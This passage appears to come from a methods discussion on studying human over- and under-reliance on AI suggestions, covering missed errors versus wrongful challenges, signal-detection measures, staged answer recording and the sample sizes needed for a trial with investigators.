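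Researchers should count both *missed errors* (overreliance) and *wrongful challenges* (under-reliance), because one can fall while the other rises. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), written reasons from an AI made people reject fewer of its correct suggestions about tutoring but accept more of its wrong ones. Experienced tutors sometimes rejected correct suggestions. If a panel made everybody suspicious, they would miss fewer errors but make more wrongful challenges. Researchers could detect this with the formulas that Benk and Miller use, treating "the agent is wrong" as the signal, because *c* would fall while *d′* stayed the same.

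The count of wrongful challenges should also separate those that end with the right answer from those that end with the wrong one. An investigator who questions a true match, runs the test and then accepts the match has lost three minutes, but she loses a lead if the agent accepts her objection and she deletes the match.

The researchers could find out which part of the panel helps by recording each person's answer after every stage, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* did to separate the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation. But asking for an answer at every stage is a form of cognitive forcing, so some participants should see the whole panel at once.

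Such a trial needs more experts than most studies recruit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed errors from 60% to 45%, each group needs about 170 judgements of wrong answers. With 12 planted errors per person, that means 15 investigators per group if the judgements are independent. But one person's judgements tend to be correlated, and a correlation of only 0.1 doubles the number to about 30 per group, or 120 in total. Researchers could recruit fewer if each investigator used several versions of the panel, in random order, on different sets of pairs, though habits learned with one version might carry over to the next.
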